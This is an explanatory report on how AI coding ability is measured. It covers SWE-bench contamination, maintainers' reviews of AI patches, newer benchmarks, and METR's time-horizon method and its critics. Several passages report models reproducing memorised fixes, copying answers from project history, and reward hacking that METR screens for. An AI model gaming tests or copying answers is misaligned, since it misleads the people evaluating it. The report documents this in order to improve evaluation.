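OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Django's public release notes contain that information.

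OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get a model to reveal details that it could have learned only in training. All three models reproduced the human fix or details of the task description verbatim for some tasks. In one case, Gemini was given little more than the task's ID and produced the complete fix with the correct line numbers.

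These transcripts are strong evidence that the models had seen some solutions, but they don't show how much this raised total scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't estimate the overall effect. Anthropic screened its own results for memorised patches and, according to the summary *SWE-bench*, argued that contamination did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, so it stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark, after deleting each project's later history so that an agent can't look up the fix. However, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed".

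### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR has run two studies of how often tests pass code that no maintainer would want.

In August 2025 METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's work passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it was. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these passing pull requests ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

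METR considers these repair times very rough. Both projects are mature and have stricter standards than most software, and the scaffold was basic. Four passing pull requests are also far too few to give a reliable rate.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged them years before. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%.

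Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, and the gap appeared in all three projects. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. When METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

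The agents got one attempt, while human contributors normally receive comments and revise. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run. The study does not show whether newer models would do better or worse.

The rate of improvement matters more than the level for judging sustained progress. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had set records on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. One improvement barely showed up in the test results. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches under review and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but METR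 found that Sonnet 4.5's code was noticeably better in quality.

### The replacements

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed to be harder and less exposed to contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average human fix changes 107 lines in four files. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are secret, and 276 come from private code that the researchers bought from startups. The public tasks use code under licences that discourage companies from training on it. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks. Contamination could account for some of that gap, though Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of company code.

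The day after OpenAI's announcement, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many had tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the original developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark's tests, copied from theirs, required this bug, so a correct solution would fail.

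OpenAI later audited the public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, investigated them and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. By then the best models scored 80.3%. As with the older benchmark, that is higher than the share of tasks OpenAI considered sound, here roughly 70%, although some broken tasks are too lenient and so raise scores.

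Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the answer from a project's history instead of working it out. When Artificial Analysis switched to another benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's combined index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. A flawed test can therefore distort the ranking of models as well as their scores.

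No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified, but newer ones each try to fix some of its faults. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects fresh tasks continuously and gives every model the same scaffold. FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, uses tasks written by the projects' maintainers and also grades how a solution is built. Senior SWE-Bench adds a judgement of code quality. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 led on the basic measure with 56.8%, against 46.5% for Claude Fable 5, but that Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9% when quality also counted. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks on private code licensed from companies.

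*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes the most careful attempt to check that a benchmark's tests grade correctly. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks for 87 projects in 11 languages. Before release, each task's grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify deliberately lazy or deceptive patches correctly. Pigott published 24 tasks and kept 76 secret.

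| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | June |
| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | 29.3% | Claude Fable 5 | June |
| Senior SWE-Bench, with quality | 29.1% | Claude Fable 5 | July |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 | September |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 67.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | November |

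The lower scores further down the table don't mean that models got worse. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, and the benchmarks define success differently. Ten tasks are also a small sample of company software, even with many attempts at each.

### Why the slowdown was not a plateau

In OpenAI's figures, scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is the most dramatic evidence that models kept improving, but it is weaker than it looks. The size of the rise depends on the starting point, since Deng and colleagues had already recorded 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and copied answers and faulty tests could have inflated the final score.

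FrontierCode is a better comparison because its graders rely mainly on tests that the agent never sees, and the maintainers who wrote the tasks know what a good solution looks like. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5 on it. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and Fable 5 scored 95%. On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, Fable 5 more than doubled the older model's score, from 13.4% to 29.3%. Anthropic was testing its own models, and one pair of models can't establish a long trend, but this difference would not have appeared if coding ability had really stopped improving.

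The results on ExpertCrowd-SWE also show that it could still distinguish between models in November. Seven models' scores spanned 35 points, and none solved every task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at 67.3% and 63.7%, were too close to separate, but both were far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, at 46.5%. Fable 5 had already reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified in June, so no later model could beat it by more than five points on that benchmark.

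## METR's time horizon: rating models by how long tasks take people

A percentage score can't go above 100, so by mid-2026 newer models had almost no room to improve on SWE-bench Verified. METR's time horizon has no maximum because it rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. The same scale can cover models that manage anything from a few seconds of work to a few days. The method still needs tasks that are too hard for the best models, and by early 2026 METR had almost run out of them.

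### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, supplied 97 of them. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The remaining 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR added these so that models from before 2023 could be rated on the same scale as later ones.

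A computer scores each of the following four tasks. The three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, when one of them is called "run.sh". The nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files. The eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading methods on past data run 30 times faster, with every function still working.

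The next step is to time people. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Nobody had timed 21 of the HCAST tasks, so the researchers estimated how long those would take. The RE-Bench tasks all have a fixed rating of eight hours.

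METR then tries the new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After that, the model attempts each task in a larger, separate set six times (the original study used eight), within limits on tokens and time. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and some tasks need repair, although the thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day.

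Part of that time goes into looking for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. A time horizon therefore depends on human judgement as well as automated checks, though the judgement covers only flagged runs.

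The method counts every run as either a success or a failure. When a task has a graded score, such as how much faster a program became, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench tasks, the threshold is the average score people reached in attempts lasting seven to nine hours.

Tasks in the same family are similar, so a model that is good at one is likely to be good at the others. To keep large families from dominating the results, METR's original study divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with up to 20 tasks in each.

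The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's human time:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *P* is 50%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, going from one hour to two makes a task harder by the same amount as going from ten hours to 20. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's successes and failures.

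### An eight-hour horizon, worked through

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope *β* of 0.6 per doubling. A two-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*) is 1.2 and the predicted success rate is 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives −1.2 and a predicted success rate of 23%.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which shows what a model can do more dependably. The formula gives 80% when *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*) is about 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, a model that has an even chance of completing an eight-hour task has an 80% chance of completing a task 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 1.6 hours long.

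Real models are similar to this example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. The slope matters to anyone using a model. If the model in the example had a slope of 1.2, its 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but its 80% horizon would be 3.6 hours. It would do better on tasks shorter than eight hours and worse on longer ones.

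At a 99% success rate, the same formula with a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 2.4 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect model could not reach 99% without cheating if two short tasks in every hundred had tests that rejected correct work.

The curve is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues thought it fitted fairly well but noticed a jump in success rates between tasks that take under a minute and the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly harder for models, so equal steps on the time scale do not always add equal difficulty.

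### What the hours mean

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but it is most often misread as the time an AI can work alone. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this mainly to agents taking fewer actions, because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks, and its chances on individual tasks can vary widely. METR rated GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes and found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of them. The actual figure could not have been much above two-thirds, so running it again would have helped less than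 the 50% figure suggests.

Time horizons are measured in the hours a person new to the project would need. To test how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors repeat a small set of changes that METR's own staff had made to its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The sample is too small to give a general conversion rate, but a model with an eight-hour horizon clearly can't be assumed to do an experienced employee's daily work.

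A horizon also doesn't apply to work in general. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. When it looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

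METR's tasks vary in how closely they resemble such work. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the solver works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their scores improved at a similar pace on both, with no plateau on the messier half. This makes it less likely that the trend comes only from the tidiest tasks, although even the messy ones had to be tasks a program could score.

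### The first trend

To measure progress, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year.

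The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. Kwa and colleagues redrew the families of tasks, then the tasks within them, and then the runs, 10,000 times. They found that the errors in different models' horizons tended to go in the same direction. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes every model look better. This shifts the whole line up but changes its slope much less, so they were more confident about the pace of growth than about any one model's horizon.

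That confidence depends on having enough tasks of the right length. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

The failed runs give some idea of what changed between models. The researchers read 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in two. Failures from giving up too soon rose from 8 to 16, but o1's failures were on harder tasks. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries something else can finish a job with many steps even if it often gets individual steps wrong, so this kind of improvement would help most on long tasks.

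Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to published SWE-bench Verified scores, using estimates of how long each repair would take a developer. The horizon on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suggest the difference may come from the estimates, which are meant to reflect how long a developer who already knows the code would take. If those estimates are especially low for the easy repairs, the early models' horizons are too short and the later rise looks steeper than it was.

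### A new suite and a faster trend

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with the 228 tasks described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its evaluations to different software, which changed the results only slightly.

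The two suites give similar long-run trends, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023, but their estimates of more recent progress differ. On the new suite, the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The ratio between the two models therefore grew from 54 to 91. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

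| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |

Both suites show faster growth when the trend line starts later, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the change of tasks. But replacing some of the tasks did raise the estimated growth for models released since 2024, from about 10 times a year to about 17 times. The lines that start in 2024 are also fitted to the fewest models, so one or two unusual releases can change them considerably.

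### Running out of long tasks

The new suite was meant to measure the strongest models more precisely, and at first it did. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on the new one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

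The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which would take well over a year at the pace Time Horizon 1.1 found for models since 2023. The measurement showed that Opus 4.6 was probably better than its predecessor but left its level very unclear.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% to locate that length. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. It never solved the other five, so much of the evidence for an upper limit came from those five. In a simple bootstrap that redraws 19 tasks at random, allowing repeats, about 9% of the samples would include two or fewer unsolved tasks. The fitted curve would then fall at much longer task lengths, making the estimated horizon much longer. METR's bootstrap redraws whole families of tasks, so a single sample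 can leave out several hard tasks at once.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, calls the suite "nearly saturated" and says longer tasks are needed. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

When SWE-bench Verified saturated, scores bunched together below the maximum and progress seemed to slow. A time horizon can instead keep rising as the task suite saturates, because fewer failures push the fitted curve further to the right, but each new estimate is less certain than the last. If a model solved every task, the data would be compatible with any sufficiently long horizon. The usual remedy is regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates toward moderate values. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation that had affected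 its published figures.

Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she raised her forecast because of the individual successes. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6 solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in February, she found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

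### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR dealt with the problem by adding harder tasks, including some that it estimates take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks give the best models more chances to fail, and METR needs those failures to estimate the task length at which the success rate falls to half. Kinniment and colleagues published the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

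Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal also writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The claim doesn't include a success rate, so it can't serve as a time horizon. A work week is about 38.5 hours, based on the 167 working hours per month in METR's original study. A model with a 50% horizon of half that length and a slope of 0.6 would have a predicted success rate of 35% on week-long tasks, so it could also finish some of them.

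Comparing the new doubling time with the original seven months also exaggerates how much the pace has changed. The seven-month figure covers models since 2019, and the original suite already gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for models released since 2024. Time Horizon 1.1 gave an even shorter one for that period. The November result is therefore good evidence that the fast growth of recent years has continued, but much weaker evidence that it has sped up again.

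The 27-hour estimate is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one for Opus 4.6. If the best horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it should have reached 27 hours by about June. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, it would have reached 27 around late October. Opus 4.6's true horizon may have been well below 12 hours, or the new tasks may be harder for models than old tasks of the same length. Either would explain the gap without a slowdown. It would be a mistake to calculate a growth rate by combining estimates from the two suites.

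For the same reason, the November result is a poor test of Cotra's forecasts. The work-week figure lies between the 24 hours she predicted in January and the 100 hours she predicted in March, but it is not a measured 50% horizon, and the tasks had changed by then.

### Fewer people with stopwatches

METR's human times became less certain as it extended its suite to longer tasks. Even in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. That is more time than all the human attempts in the original study combined.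 If half of the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in that study, METR would need about twice as many attempts to get two successful times for each task.

If every estimate of how long a task takes people were twice the true time, every model's horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is worse because it changes the doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the one-hour tasks have accurate times but the 16-hour tasks really take people only eight hours, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every 5.3 months.

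It is hard to know whether the November estimates are too high, too low or accurate without timing more people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed METR's doubling times by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves were less certain. This is reassuring about random errors, but less so about the possibility that people consistently misjudge how long multi-day tasks would take.

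When a long task can be divided, the human time overstates how much any one agent has to keep in mind, as with Willison's parser port. Better timing would not solve this problem. Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Two people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. They could split a simple browser game that takes one person a day, but its parts are so interdependent that working alone would probably be quicker. On a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the stock list.

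A colleague of Cotra's has suggested rating tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. A project that takes one person 160 hours but a team only 30 would count as a 30-hour task. This would bring the longest projects closer to the shorter tasks that agents can already do. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might also take on much larger ones by dividing them up. Cotra expects dividing projects this way to work for many software projects but not all. Someone has to plan the division, and she estimates that splitting a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without seeing the whole might itself be a two-month task.

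## Statistical tests of the trend and of its pace

Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and METR's more recent figures suggest that they are now growing faster. The exponential trend held up well when other researchers reanalysed the data. There is much less evidence for the speed-up, and that evidence depends on a few recent models, on estimates of how long people need for the longest tasks and, in the newest results, on models that the public can't use.

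### Does a longer task mean a harder task?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and checked how well each method predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The flexible curve did better on all 12 of their measures. It was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it was nearly flat.

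Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in horizon. Suppose a model solves 49% of 3-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, and its successor solves 55% and 51%. The successor solves six more tasks in every hundred, but the 50% horizon rises from just under 3 minutes to just over 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

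The correction matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same estimates.

None of this removes the exponential trend, which Fithian and Nguyen say they do not challenge. The method can't have created the growth, because it doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons. Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, after stretching the ability scale to match METR's. The points almost coincided with METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The two statisticians suggest that METR's graph may really show ability, with the hours as approximate labels.

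*BRIDGE* (2026), an earlier analysis of METR's data, found that a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible, because the flat stretch covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours. Neither analysis covers tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 30 and 200 hours, horizons will grow quickly through that range with little gain in ability. If it rises steeply, steady gains in ability will look like a slowdown.

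### Timing errors and the slope

METR treats the human time for each task as exact. The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found doubling times within 10% of METR's, but much less certain horizons. A systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, because METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the horizon and the error only shifts that line up or down. A factor of 2.3 shifts it by 1.2 doublings. Time Horizon 1.1 estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023, so an error of that size would mean that models reached any given horizon about five months earlier or later than the graph shows.

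An error in the task times changes the slope only if it differs between short and long tasks. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR argues that even such an error would matter little over the long run, because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the times were right for the shortest tasks and gradually became twice too long for the longest, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one. The same error would distort estimates of recent progress more, because recent progress covers fewer doublings. According to the note, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

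The longest task times may be overestimates. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks rated longest are probably there partly because their times were overestimated. For example, an eight-hour task counts among the longest if it is rated at 20 hours, but not if it is rated at three. METR's rough correction lowered the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%.

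Such a correction has a modest effect on the long trend. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Cutting only the later horizon by 30% raises the doubling time to 5 months, and cutting it by 60% raises it to 5.7 months.

Another possible bias works in the opposite direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than that. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

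### The case against the graph

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the most thorough criticism of the measure, argues that METR should abandon the results altogether. METR had about three successful timings per HCAST task, from people it recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid $50 to $100 an hour. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most people earned more by working slowly. These people also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does such work every day. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection had published solutions that models could have learned in training.

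Witkin also rejects the reply that overstated task times affect only the scale, not the growth rate. Specialists couldn't finish very short tasks much faster, but they might finish long ones in a fraction of the recorded time. More accurate timings would then narrow the range of task lengths and lower the estimated growth rate.

This could happen, but its effect on the measured pace would be limited. Suppose specialists need only four hours for a task that METR lists at 16 hours, while a one-minute task still takes a minute. The range between the two tasks shrinks from 9.9 doublings to 7.9, which lengthens a doubling time of 4.3 months to 5.4 months. Growth would be noticeably slower but still exponential, with the horizon more than quadrupling each year.

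Some of Witkin's own evidence also points to faster growth. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing this overhead could halve the length of a ten-minute task but would hardly affect a ten-hour one, so the range of task lengths would widen.

METR has since checked the effect of public tasks by recalculating horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it had done very well on the public RE-Bench problems. METR thought those scores looked legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Contamination therefore doesn't seem to explain the long trend, although a handful of public tasks had a large effect on the newest point at the time.

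Witkin correctly points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times, and expects that including it would reveal enormous errors. When ErnestScribbler included it, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. The wider intervals account for random variation among the people METR timed, but not for how differently another group might have performed.

The critics have a stronger case about what the hours mean. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that an intriguing graph doesn't necessarily mean very much, and that only some of this one made sense. METR concedes much of this. It found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate,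 though price should roughly indicate how many hours a job takes. METR doesn't explain this in its note.

Supporters of the trend often reply that many other benchmarks show similar growth. In a comment at Transformer, which published the article, Witkin answered that those benchmarks share the faults of METR's, because many use guessed human times and the leading laboratories tune their models for all of them. This is a fair point, since benchmarks made of checkable tasks are not independent measurements of progress.

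Still, Witkin's objections weaken the estimates of horizon length in hours far more than the estimate of growth. The horizon rose about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Timing errors could account for that rise only if METR had timed its short tasks correctly and overstated its long ones by a factor of well over a hundred, and nothing in the criticism suggests errors that large. METR likewise stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast that models would reach one-month tasks around 2030, but its note puts little weight on any one model's horizon.

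### Signs of a faster pace

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, progress in 2025 was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. Such short-run estimates depend heavily on the newest horizons, which are the least certain.

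Opus 4.6 is an extreme example. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that it solved 98% of the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, so those tasks provide almost no information about its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Its few failures on short tasks can still distort the estimate. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, and failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

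Benjamin Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6's horizon was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, though well within the margin of error, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%.

Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress, only one of which was METR's time horizon, and found faster progress on three of the four. Another measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI built the third from mathematics tests and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and gives it no tools.

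Indexes of this kind use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI gives this formula for its mathematics index:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*P* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning on this scale, even though a point doesn't correspond to any amount of work. The ECI can also add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, but any contamination or reward hacking that affects benchmark scores also affects the ECI.

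For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so for that measure a straight line means a constant doubling time and acceleration means growth faster than exponential.

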